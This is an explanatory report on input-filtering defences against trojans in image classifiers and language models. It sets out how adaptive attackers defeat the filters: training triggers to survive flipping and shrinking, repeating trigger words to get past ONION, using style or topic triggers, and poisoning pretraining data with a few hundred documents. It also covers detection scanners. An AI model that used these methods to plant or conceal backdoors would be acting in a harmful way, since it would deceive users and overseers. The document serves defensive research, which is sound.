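| Trigger and dataset | ZIP | FIRE, first triggered image | FIRE, tenth triggered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 27.19% | 22.56% | 86.22% |
| Overlay, CIFAR-10 | 45.00% | 25.44% | 64.00% |
| Warp, CIFAR-10 | 33.63% | 17.56% | 71.44% |
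| Patch, traffic signs | 6.25% | 76.53% | 86.95% |
| Overlay, traffic signs | 31.25% | 34.61% | 61.89% |
| Warp, traffic signs | 31.25% | 20.29% | 42.32% |

FIRE did better than ZIP in 9 of 21 tests on the first triggered image and in all 21 by the tenth. FIRE took about 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per image, compared with about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds for ZIP. But ZIP did much worse in these tests than in Yu and colleagues' tests, where it recovered 82.13% of CIFAR-10 images with a small patch, so the comparison may overstate FIRE's advantage. ShrinkPad was faster than either and sometimes more accurate. Against a trigger hidden in the frequencies of traffic-sign images, ShrinkPad recovered 91.73% of images, while FIRE recovered 76.37% by the tenth triggered image.

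FIRE needs few clean images. Ahlers and colleagues used 100, and about 10 were enough against most attacks. But the defender must be able to read and change the model's internal activity, so a customer whose vendor returns only labels can't use FIRE.

FIRE also needs an extremely accurate detector. When Ahlers and colleagues mixed clean images in with the flagged ones, recovered accuracy at the tenth image fell by 1.22 points on average with 10% clean images and by 4.25 points with 20%. In the decision-tree example, more than 99.9% of the flagged inputs are clean.

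At that level, the estimate fails. If a share r of the flagged inputs have the trigger and the rest are typical clean images, the flagged average moves only a share r of the way from the clean average to the triggered one. Four-fifths of the shift remains when 80% of the flagged inputs are triggered, but less than a thousandth remains with the decision trees. FIRE would then subtract something largely unrelated to the trigger, introducing an error whenever this changed the label of a clean image the model had classified correctly.

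Suppose again that one input in 10,000 has a trigger. For 80% of flagged inputs to contain triggers, even a detector that caught every trigger could flag at most about one clean input in 40,000. The tenth triggered input would arrive after about 100,000 inputs, and until then FIRE would have fewer examples than it had in its best results.

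## What happens when the attacker plans for the filter?

An adaptive attacker knows what kind of filter the defender uses and designs the trojan to survive it. In 2020, Li and colleagues found a weakness in existing trojans and tested two filters that exploit it. Then, as an adaptive attacker would, they trained trojans without that weakness.

### A patch two pixels out of place

Their trigger was a 3 × 3 square of black and grey pixels in a corner of CIFAR-10 photographs. They shifted the training photographs slightly at random, which is standard practice, but added the square afterwards, so it was always in the same place. The trojan worked 100% of the time with the square in that place, but less than half the time when they moved the square by 2 or 3 pixels.

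A defender can move a trigger without knowing where it is by moving the whole image. One filter, Flip, mirrors each image, which moves a patch from the right-hand corner to the left. The other, ShrinkPad, shrinks the image by a few pixels and places it at a random position on a black background of the original size. A 32 × 32 image shrunk to 28 × 28 has 25 possible positions, five across and five down. Neither filter needs clean images or access to the model's weights, so a customer who can only send images to a vendor's server could use them.

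The table shows attack success for one of the two classifiers tested. In the rows marked "prepared", the attacker had trained the trojan to withstand such changes.

| Trigger | No filter | Flip | ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 100.0% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| Square, prepared | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Faint square | 100.0% | 0.8% | 18.2% | 1.8% |
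| Faint square, prepared | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Symmetric, correct labels | 98.7% | 98.8% | 24.2% | 4.8% |
| Symmetric, correct labels, prepared | 96.4% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 98.7% |

When the attacker had not planned for the filter, Flip stopped both square triggers and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. It did nothing against the label-consistent attack, whose trigger was symmetric and so looked the same after flipping. ShrinkPad stopped all three triggers when it shrank the image by 4 pixels, but this lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 to 4.3 points across the two classifiers. Shrinking by only 2 pixels let many more triggers through.

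Li and colleagues also mapped which pixels mattered most to the classifier's decision. In an unfiltered image with a trigger, these were mainly the trigger's pixels. When the attacker had not planned for the filter and the filter moved the trigger, they were mainly the pixels along the object's outlines.

### Training the trojan to expect the filter

Li and colleagues randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images while training a trojaned model. The model learned to respond to the trigger in many positions and at slightly different sizes, which made both filters useless.

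ShrinkPad leaves black borders around the image. If only the poisoned training images had these borders, the model might learn to treat the border as a trigger. To rule out that explanation, they altered the clean training images in the same way for this test.

An attacker may prepare a trojan like this without thinking about filters, because a sticker on a real object appears at a different place and size in every photograph. Li and colleagues printed triggered images and photographed them from different distances. The prepared trojan worked in every photograph they show, while the unprepared one failed in all of them. Anyone who wants a trojan to work through a camera has to make it tolerate small movements, and this also protects it from Flip and ShrinkPad.

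Later tests of ShrinkPad mostly agree, with two exceptions. The table compares an ordinary patch with one prepared by this method.

| Tested by the developers of | Images | Ordinary patch after ShrinkPad | Prepared patch after ShrinkPad |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemPurify | CIFAR-10 | 2.85% | 91.14% |
| SemPurify | Traffic signs | 3.30% | 3.04% |
| SemPurify | Imagenette | 1.07% | 85.26% |
| REFINE | CIFAR-10 | 13.37% | 13.67% |
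| REFINE | ImageNet, 50 classes | 2.65% | 56.73% |

On Imagenette, the prepared patch worked more often with ShrinkPad than without it, when its success rate was 69.09%.

Clean accuracy may help explain the traffic-sign result. In the CIFAR-10 test by Yu and colleagues, the model with the ordinary patch classified 57.99% of clean images correctly after ShrinkPad, and the model with the prepared patch classified 91.45% correctly. The second model had learned to handle shrunken images in general, including those without the trigger. On traffic signs, the figures were 41.84% and 43.87%, so the model with the prepared patch seems to have learned almost nothing about shrunken signs, with or without the trigger.

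The other exception is harder to explain. In the CIFAR-10 test by Chen, Shao and colleagues, the model with the prepared patch still classified 90.07% of shrunken clean images correctly, but the patch rarely worked. Their ShrinkPad may have moved or shrunk the patch further than the attacker's training allowed for.

### Who moves first?

The attacker has to finish the trojan before the defender chooses a filter. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, note that preparing a trojan for a known filter is easy, but that attackers usually know nothing about what happens to an input before the model receives it. An attacker who doesn't know the filter can prepare for a range of common changes.

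The attacker may guess the wrong filter. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues tested the same prepared patch against filters that do more than move the image. ZIP, DataElixir, SampDetox and SemPurify each cut its success rate from 100% to about 1% or less, and BDMAE cut it to 16.14%. Preparing for one kind of filter therefore gives the attacker little protection against another, so a defender gains by keeping the choice of filter secret.

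However, the attacker chooses the input after the filter is in place, so a filter that always makes the same change offers little protection once the attacker knows what the change is. For example, if the filter flips every image, the attacker can put the patch in the opposite corner, and the flip will move it to the position that activates the trojan. The attacker doesn't need to retrain anything.

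Randomness makes this harder, since the attacker can't tell in advance what the filter will do to a particular image. But it also gives an attacker who can try again a new chance each time. If a trigger gets through with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 4%, an attacker who can make 20 attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. An automated door could limit the number of attempts by locking after a few failures, but an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign gets a new attempt with every car that passes.

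### How strong was REFINE's attacker?

In REFINE, the defender waits until the attacker has delivered the model, then secretly shuffles the meanings of its labels at random and trains a filter to match. Every label must change meaning, which leaves about 1.3 million ways to shuffle ten labels.

Chen, Shao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the method but not the shuffle. This attacker builds a filter like REFINE's with a random shuffle of its own, then trains the trojaned model further to minimise:

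L = L_b + γ · L_refine

L_b is the loss from the original trojan training, which keeps the trigger working on unfiltered images. L_refine is the loss that REFINE uses to train its filter, and γ sets the weight of L_refine. The attacker lowers L_refine in advance so that the defender's training will have little left to change.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 50 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success after REFINE, ordinary attacker | 1.07% | 0.70% |
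| Attack success after REFINE, adaptive attacker | 0.98% | 1.09% |
| Clean accuracy without REFINE, ordinary attacker | 91.74% | 66.94% |
| Clean accuracy without REFINE, adaptive attacker | 84.53% | 58.39% |

The adaptive attacker gained almost nothing, and the trojaned model lost 7 to 9 points of clean accuracy, which might deter a buyer. Chen, Shao and colleagues say the attacker gained so little mostly because the defender can choose another shuffle and train a very different filter.

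The attacker's formula suggests a simpler reason, which is that neither of its terms rewards the trigger for working after filtering. L_refine measures only how well clean images keep their labels, because REFINE trains its filter on clean images, and L_b rewards the trigger only for working without a filter. Li and colleagues' attacker succeeded by training on poisoned images that had already gone through the filter's changes, and this test did not try that kind of attack on REFINE.

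An attacker who plans for the filter would still not know the shuffle. This hinders an attacker who wants a particular label much more than one who would accept any wrong label.

### A trigger made inside an image generator

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) describes an attack on people who enlarge a small training set with computer-generated pictures. The attacker puts the trigger into the generator's internal representation partway through producing a picture, and the remaining steps blend the trigger into the result. The poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. When 20 volunteers tried to pick the poisoned picture out of groups of five, they were wrong about 80% of the time, the same as guessing.

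Xiang and colleagues then applied DataElixir, which repaints suspicious images with a diffusion model. They used small samples of the datasets, with 100 original images per class.

| Dataset | Attack success without DataElixir | Attack success with DataElixir |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 sample | 98.27% | 78.28% |
| ImageNet sample, 10 classes | 72.44% | 51.20% |
| Celebrity faces sample | 97.56% | 81.50% |

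DataElixir can clean either training data or inputs, and the test result means something different in each case. They list it among defences that clean training data, but they do not say which they cleaned in the test. If they cleaned the training data, the result shows that enough of the trigger survived for a model to learn it. In that case, it does not show how often an input filter would stop the finished trojan, because the test images would have carried the trigger at full strength.

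The trigger may be hard for such filters to remove in either case. Xiang and colleagues did not design it against DataElixir, but an image generator produced it, so it may resemble a diffusion model's output. In the two-pixel example, it would be like the trigger (1, 1), which lies along the clean data.

They also computed the trigger so that even a classifier with no trojan would lean towards the target class. Part of the trigger's success may therefore come from weaknesses that every classifier has.

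### What happened to filters against adversarial examples

Attackers exploited those weaknesses with adversarial examples before they planted trojans in image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input with a small change computed to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. A trojan trigger can be any sticker, because the model has learned to respond to it. An adversarial change usually has to be calculated for each image, but the attacker can calculate it after seeing the filter, so that the change survives filtering.

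Many filters have failed against attackers who planned for them. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes how one group recommended JPEG compression as a very effective defence and another bypassed it entirely. JPEG rounds off values in the image, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has either no effect on the output or a sudden one. This prevents an attacker from usefully calculating which way to change the pixel. But the model was still vulnerable, and the calculation worked again once the second group replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation.

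Diffusion filters have a similar history. One group broke an early filter and proposed an improved version, but tested that version only against the attack that broke the original.

Räber and colleagues ran their own attacks on filters that compress and rebuild ImageNet photographs. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. With JPEG, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.24%. With the two best filters, which fill in realistic detail, it fell to about 21%. With versions of those two filters that produced less realistic detail, it fell to 9% and 12%. They found no sign that the better filters were only hiding the weakness, as JPEG had.

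*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 test of an AI agent that shops online. The agent had to pick a named product from five on a page, while an attacker altered the photograph of a wrong one. The attacker could change pixel values by up to 64 steps out of 255, and the changes were visible. The table shows how often the agent still chose correctly on 60 pages.

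| Filter | Attacker doesn't know the filter | Attacker knows the filter |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion filter | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion filter, more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The diffusion filters held up much better than JPEG. Using more noise helped most against the attacker who knew the filter, but it also raised the loss on clean pages from 3.0 to 5.3 points. Lin and colleagues caution that a better attack could lower the figures for the diffusion filters.

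Keeping the filter secret may not help much. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, computed adversarial examples against one public diffusion filter and tried them on eight other filters, including blurring, JPEG and several diffusion methods. On average, 79% of the images fooled the classifier behind these filters, compared with 16% when the attacker had ignored filters. Wang and colleagues warn that switching between filters at random may also fail, because one image can get past many of them.

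### Do those failures carry over to trojans?

Results from adversarial examples apply only partly to trojans. A trojan attacker can train the model to have a weakness that survives the filter, whereas an adversarial attacker has to find one, but the trojan attacker must do this before seeing the filter. The CIFAR-10 tests of the prepared patch suggest that a trojan built for one kind of filter often fails against another, while Wang and colleagues' adversarial examples mostly succeeded. But that patch was prepared for flipping and shrinking, which have little in common with a diffusion filter. A trojan trained against one diffusion filter might well survive others, and neither set of tests covered this.

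A dishonest vendor who has planted a trojan can also attack with adversarial examples. The vendor has the model's weights, so after learning which filter a customer uses, it can compute adversarial examples against the model and the filter together. A filter that stops every trigger would not stop these. They are less useful to an attacker who can only put a sticker on a road sign, because the computed change has to survive being printed and photographed.

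Given this record, it is important to test trojan filters against adaptive attackers, but some have not been tested this way. Liu and colleagues did not run such a test on their auto-encoder in 2017. Li and colleagues tested their prepared trojans against flipping and shrinking but not against the auto-encoder. The main experiments on SemPurify, published in October 2026, include the prepared patch but no trojan trained to survive SemPurify. Its low attack success rates were therefore measured against attackers who had planned for a different filter or for none.

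### A trojan that no test can find

Researchers can only test the attacks they think of, but a mathematical proof can cover every attack of a certain kind, and the result of one such proof favours the attacker.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker can add a trojan to any classifier so that nobody can feasibly find it just by sending inputs and reading outputs. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a string of data that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trojaned model checks whether some of the input's values form a valid signature for the rest and changes its answer if they do, so a defender would have to forge a signature to find a trigger.

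They also proved a stronger result for some simple kinds of network in which training leaves a layer of random weights unchanged. An attacker can tamper with those weights in a way that even a defender who can read the whole network cannot feasibly detect, assuming certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. The result does not cover the large image classifiers in the tests above.

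Where these results apply, trigger inversion cannot work, and neither can any filter that depends on recovering the trigger first. Purification may still work, because the theorems guarantee that the trojan is hard to find but not that its triggers survive a filter. A signature is valid only for the exact data that the attacker signed, so a filter that changed any of those values would disarm the trigger, unless the attacker had built in some tolerance.

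### Removing a trojan without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a defender can sometimes remove a trojan that is impossible to detect, and the simplest version needs only arithmetic.

Suppose a model is meant to multiply its input by 3 and does so for nearly all inputs, but an attacker has made it output 0 when the input is 7. When a defender receives a 7, they pick a random number, such as 20, and run the model on 27 and 20 instead of on 7. The model outputs 81 and 60, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7.

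The attacker can't get around this defense by choosing a cleverer trigger, because each number the model receives is random and so is very unlikely to be a trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the chance that either of the two answers is wrong is at most 2%. The defender can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common result.

This is an extreme form of input filtering that needs only the model's answers. But it relies on the defender knowing that the true answers follow a simple rule. The proofs cover tasks where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function with a few dominant frequencies. Image recognition has no known rule of this kind. If the defender adds random pixels to a picture of a stop sign and queries the model, they can't recover "stop sign" by subtracting something from its answer.

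### Guarantees for small triggers

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for images, provided that the trigger is small. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the model gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the input smaller than R can alter this label, where:

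R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R is a distance, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences across all colour values. The proof makes no assumptions about the model, so it holds for a trojaned one, even if the attacker knows everything about the filter.

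However, the guarantee covers only very small changes. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and 90% of the noisy copies agree. R is then 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. Turning a single pixel of a grey image from black to white is a change of size 1, so even a one-pixel patch is outside the guarantee. If 99.9% of the copies agreed, R would be 0.77, which is still too small. A faint overlay on a 32 × 32 colour image alters 3,072 values, and R = 0.32 covers the overlay only if each value changes by less than about 1.5 steps out of 255.

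More noise would increase R but also make the picture harder to recognise. The model may not tolerate even moderate noise unless it was trained with some, and the buyer of a finished model has no control over how it was trained.

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extended this kind of guarantee to cover poisoned training data as well as the trigger. Its method trains many models on noisy copies of the dataset, so only a defender who controls the training can use it.

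Filters can give a different guarantee against patches. *PatchCleanser* (2022) masks part of the image and moves the mask around, so that at least one position hides any patch up to a chosen size. If the model's labels disagree, the filter adds a second mask to decide which label to trust. If the model would label the clean image correctly under any two of these masks, no single patch up to that size can change the filter's answer, because one of the masks always hides the whole patch. This guarantee also holds for a trojaned model and an attacker who knows the filter.

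The defender can use labelled clean images to measure how often the model passes the two-mask test, but has to assume a maximum patch size. An overlay, a warp or a rotation affects the whole image, so no mask can hide it.

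## Does input filtering work for language models?

An image filter can weaken a trigger gradually. A little blur, some noise or a shift of two pixels may disable it, and the picture usually stays recognisable. A text filter can't make such gradual changes, because a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the filter can only keep, delete or replace each one. Deleting a single word can reverse the meaning of an instruction, as when "not" is removed from "do not send the payment".

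Text triggers also come in many kinds. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 trojaned language models in *ToxScreen*. Some responded to the single token "pls", some to the phrase "the year is 2027", some to any request written in Gen-Z slang, and some to names for Joe Biden. The clean training prompts for the date trigger contained "the year is 2026", so a single digit separated a harmless prompt from a triggered one. In *MetaBackdoor*, an attack from 2026, the trigger lies in the positions of the tokens, not the words, so a filter has no suspicious word to find.

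### Deleting the odd word out

Early attacks on text classifiers mostly inserted a rare word such as "cf", or a fixed sentence. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, reasoned that an inserted word makes a sentence less fluent, and built a filter that looks for such words. ONION uses GPT-2, an early public language model, to calculate a sentence's perplexity, which is high when the words are hard to predict:

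p = (1 / (P₁ · P₂ · … · Pₙ))^(1/n)

Here n is the number of words, and Pᵢ is the probability that GPT-2 gives to word i after reading the words before it. ONION then deletes each word in turn and gives it a suspicion score:

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence, and pᵢ is the perplexity without word i. If the score is above a threshold, ONION removes the word before the classifier sees the sentence.

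The table works through an example with invented probabilities.

| Text | Probability of each word | Perplexity | Score of the deleted word |
|---|---|---|---|
| I love cf this movie | 1/10, 1/20, 1/100,000, 1/50, 1/10 | 100 | |
| I love this movie | 1/10, 1/20, 1/5, 1/10 | 10 | 90 for "cf" |
| I cf this movie | 1/10, 1/100,000, 1/50, 1/10 | 150 | −50 for "love" |

Deleting "cf" makes the sentence much easier to predict, while deleting "love" makes it harder. In real film reviews, the trigger words "mn" and "tq" scored 148.78 and 211.49. But the trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in one review, and the harmless word "soccer" scored 86.90 in another. A threshold low enough to remove that "mb" would remove "soccer" too.

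On average, ONION lowered attack success by 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one point. Among 912 reviews with a rare trigger word, ONION removed the trigger from 690. The model still gave 18.12% of those the attacker's label, in some cases probably through ordinary misclassification. ONION missed the trigger in the other 222, and all of those attacks succeeded, no matter how many harmless words it had deleted.

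*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) reports a much larger loss of clean accuracy. ONION cut attack success on film reviews from 100% to 29.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 95.3% to 56.2%, close to guessing between two labels. A stricter threshold may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Qi and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0, which removes every word whose deletion lowers the perplexity, and clean accuracy fell by only 2.15 points on average.

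An attacker can defeat the score by repeating the trigger. Suppose the example sentence contains "cf" twice in a row, and GPT-2 gives the second "cf" a probability of 1/100 because it has just read the first. The perplexity is 100 with both words and stays at 100 after deleting either one, so each word scores 0 and the filter keeps both. *UOR* (2023) offers this explanation for an attack that inserted several trigger words and got past ONION. Inserted sentences cause a similar problem, because deleting one word of "I watched this movie" leaves the rest in place.

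### Rewriting the whole sentence

A filter can also rewrite the entire text through back-translation, which translates the input into another language and then back again. This resembles an auto-encoder with the foreign sentence as the bottleneck, because that sentence has to preserve the meaning but not the exact wording. A trigger that depends only on wording therefore has a fair chance of disappearing.

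Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Hidden Killer* using a sentence structure as the trigger, which back-translation might be expected to destroy. They rewrote training reviews so that each began with a subordinate clause. For example, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The structure appears in about 0.01% of the original reviews. The rewritten reviews contain no out-of-place words, and people mostly failed to pick them out of a mixed set.

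The table shows attack success on film reviews for BERT, a widely used text classifier. Back-translation used Google's translation service to translate the reviews into Chinese and back. The last column shows results for a filter that Qi and colleagues designed against this particular trigger. The filter rewrites every review as a plain subject-and-verb sentence.

| Trigger | No filter | ONION | Back-translation | Plain-sentence rewrite |
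|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 40.30% | 49.94% | 58.27% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 81.31% | 53.79% | 66.37% |
| Sentence structure | 98.18% | 98.02% | 91.64% | 61.97% |

ONION had almost no effect on the sentence-structure trigger, as expected of a filter that looks for odd words. Back-translation did little better, because a translator usually keeps the order of clauses when the other language allows it. Only the filter designed for this trigger made much difference, and most attacks still succeeded against it.

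The rewriting filters were also less effective against rare words than the drop in attack success from 100% suggests. After back-translation, the model misclassified about 15% of clean reviews. If every trigger had disappeared, attack success should have fallen to roughly that level, but it stayed near 50%. Many of the rare words probably remained after translation, since "cf" has no translation.

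Clean accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points with back-translation and by 9 to 12 points with the plain-sentence rewrite. Qi and colleagues concluded that this loss makes both filters impractical. Better translation might reduce the loss. In the 2023 test, back-translation through French lowered accuracy by 9.5 points on film reviews but by only 5.1 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attacks still succeeded 42.2% and 22.5% of the time, respectively.

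A trigger can also be a writing style, which requires no odd words. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites text to sound like the Bible or a poem. The attack works more than 90% of the time and resists ONION. A paraphraser might remove such a trigger, but only if it writes in its own plain style instead of imitating the input's.

Today's language models paraphrase far better than the systems of 2021, but better paraphrasing can preserve the trigger. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the trigger was an emoji in a request for advice on designing algorithms. A language model with 72 billion parameters reworded the request but kept its meaning and the emoji, so the trojan still worked. One example can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates the difficulty that careful paraphrasing tends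 to keep whatever the user seems to have included on purpose.

### A filter that sets off the trojan

The traces a rewriting system leaves in text can themselves be the trigger, a risk with no close parallel among the image filters. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) describes an attack whose trigger is the formal wording that tends to result from machine-translating text into another language and back. Translation systems learn largely from news and encyclopaedia articles, so their output is more formal than ordinary writing. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) mentions a similar attack in which paraphrasing by one particular language model is the trigger.

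A defender who rewrote every input with the same system as the attacker would add the trigger to clean inputs, causing the model to misbehave for ordinary users. This requires the defender's rewriter to leave much the same traces as the attacker's, which is plausible when a few translation services and language models do most of the world's rewriting. Unlike most filter failures, this one would show up in a test on clean inputs.

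### When the trigger is part of the meaning

A paraphrase is useful only if it keeps the meaning. Suppose a trojan responds to every text whose meaning belongs to some set T, such as all questions about Joe Biden. If x is one of those questions and g(x) is a faithful paraphrase, then:

meaning(g(x)) = meaning(x), so if meaning(x) is in T, meaning(g(x)) is in T as well.

Better paraphrasing can't remove a trigger that is the subject of the prompt. "Summarise Joe Biden's economic record" might become "Give a short account of how the economy did under the 46th US president", which is still a question about Biden. A paraphrase would have to change the subject to avoid activating the trojan, and then the user would get the wrong answer. Image filters have the same problem when the trigger is an object that belongs in the photograph, such as reading glasses.

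A real trojan may respond to wording as well as meaning, so a paraphrase could still stop one that had learned its topic narrowly. But Hughes and colleagues found a trojan that had learned its topic too broadly. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on various names for Joe Biden, excluding "Joe Biden" itself. The trojan also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. A filter that replaced one politician's name with another's would have changed the question without stopping the trojan.

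They also trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, so there was no inserted word for a filter to delete. Across six model sizes, the strongest version at each size did so on 55% to 100% of inputs with the trigger and at most 3% of inputs without it.

Conditions such as a date fall in between. A filter can delete the year without changing the answer if the prompt includes it only as background, but not if the question is about this year's tax rules. The defender would need a filter that can identify which facts each question depends on, and an attacker could choose a condition that many questions depend on.

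### How few documents plant a trojan?

An attacker can plant a trojan in a language model without any access to its makers, because the training text includes much of the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much text this takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest of these trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, got either half or double that amount per parameter.

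Each set of training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. According to Anthropic's account of the study, a poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

The experiment compared the perplexity of each model's continuations of 300 ordinary texts with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 already means visibly worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

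The study found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage, which would make larger models harder to poison. The finding also held when Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model so that a trigger switched its output from English to German, and when they fine-tuned chat models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

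The study did not test input filters, but one might work against its trigger. The bracketed word rarely appears in ordinary prose and adds nothing to most questions, so deleting it would do little harm. It would do more harm in prompts about computers, where "sudo" is a common command. In the language-switching and fine-tuning experiments, strings that resembled the trigger seldom set off the trojan, so a filter that changed only part of the trigger might be enough.

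That should not be taken as a general rule. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and tried random subsets of its tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the trojan about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Another model was much less responsive to fragments. The researchers found no clear link between a model's response to fragments and its size or training method, so a defender can't predict how much of a trigger a filter has to remove. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words also activated trojans in language models.

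The poisoned-document study also does not establish how many documents a topic trigger would need. A topic may be harder to learn than a fixed string, or it may be easier because a model already has some internal representation of it. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result extends to larger models or more complex behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a trojan planted this way survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching trojan.

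### Searching a language model for its trigger

If the defender can recover a fixed trigger, filtering is simple because a program can search every input for that string. But as with image patches, there are too many candidates to find the trigger by guessing, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token phrases.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that trojaned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their training. Their scanner uses this as a shortcut to find the trigger.

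1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings, and the model often writes out poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out strings that recur.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model largely ignores the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and that output differs from what it would normally write.

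The scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. Among models trained to give a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 trojaned ones and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In a harder test, where the trigger made the model write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger from most of six models. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

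The method depends on the trigger being a string that the model can repeat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the underlying idea on a trojan that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the trigger. That text was an ordinary question about a book title and would not have set off the trojan.

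Hughes and colleagues tested simpler searches on a much larger collection of models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They added the real trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

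This was a limited search, because they put the trigger on the candidate list and inserted every candidate where the trigger had been in training. Still, it shows that a working single-token trigger often stands out from other tokens. A defender could run the same test on a model's whole vocabulary, which would take several million model runs.

Sometimes the trigger did not stand out. In one trojaned model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label. Searches that used the model's weights to build a trigger step by step, much as Neural Cleanse does for images, found general-purpose strings that make models misbehave, the text version of pseudo-triggers, but never the real trigger. Measuring how each candidate affected the link between the model's weights and its behaviour removed most of these false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones.

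*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) presented a method that reads the trigger from the weights without running the model. On two small models, its top candidate was a token from the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary trojans. The paper also tested an attacker who knew about the method, froze part of the network during training and altered that part afterwards, and recovery fell to 0 of 16. In the eight models where the attacker had filled the frozen part with noise, the trigger still worked every time.

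Triggers that are topics or conditions remain much harder to recover. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes methods for finding triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal activity. These methods worked on toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

### Checking the model while it reads

A defender with access to the model's internal activity can look for a trigger's effect instead of the trigger itself. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters to switch from English to French or German after a fixed string. Internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, and suppressing some of these features could stop the switch. However, the experimenters used the known triggers to choose the features, so this filter depends on knowing the trigger in advance.

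There is some evidence that a detector can work without examples of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple detectors scored above 0.99 at predicting when a trojaned model was about to misbehave, where 0.5 is guessing. Some of them were trained only on general pairs of contrasting texts that did not include the trigger. However, researchers had planted the trojans in controlled test models, and an attacker who trained a model against the detector might be better at evading it.

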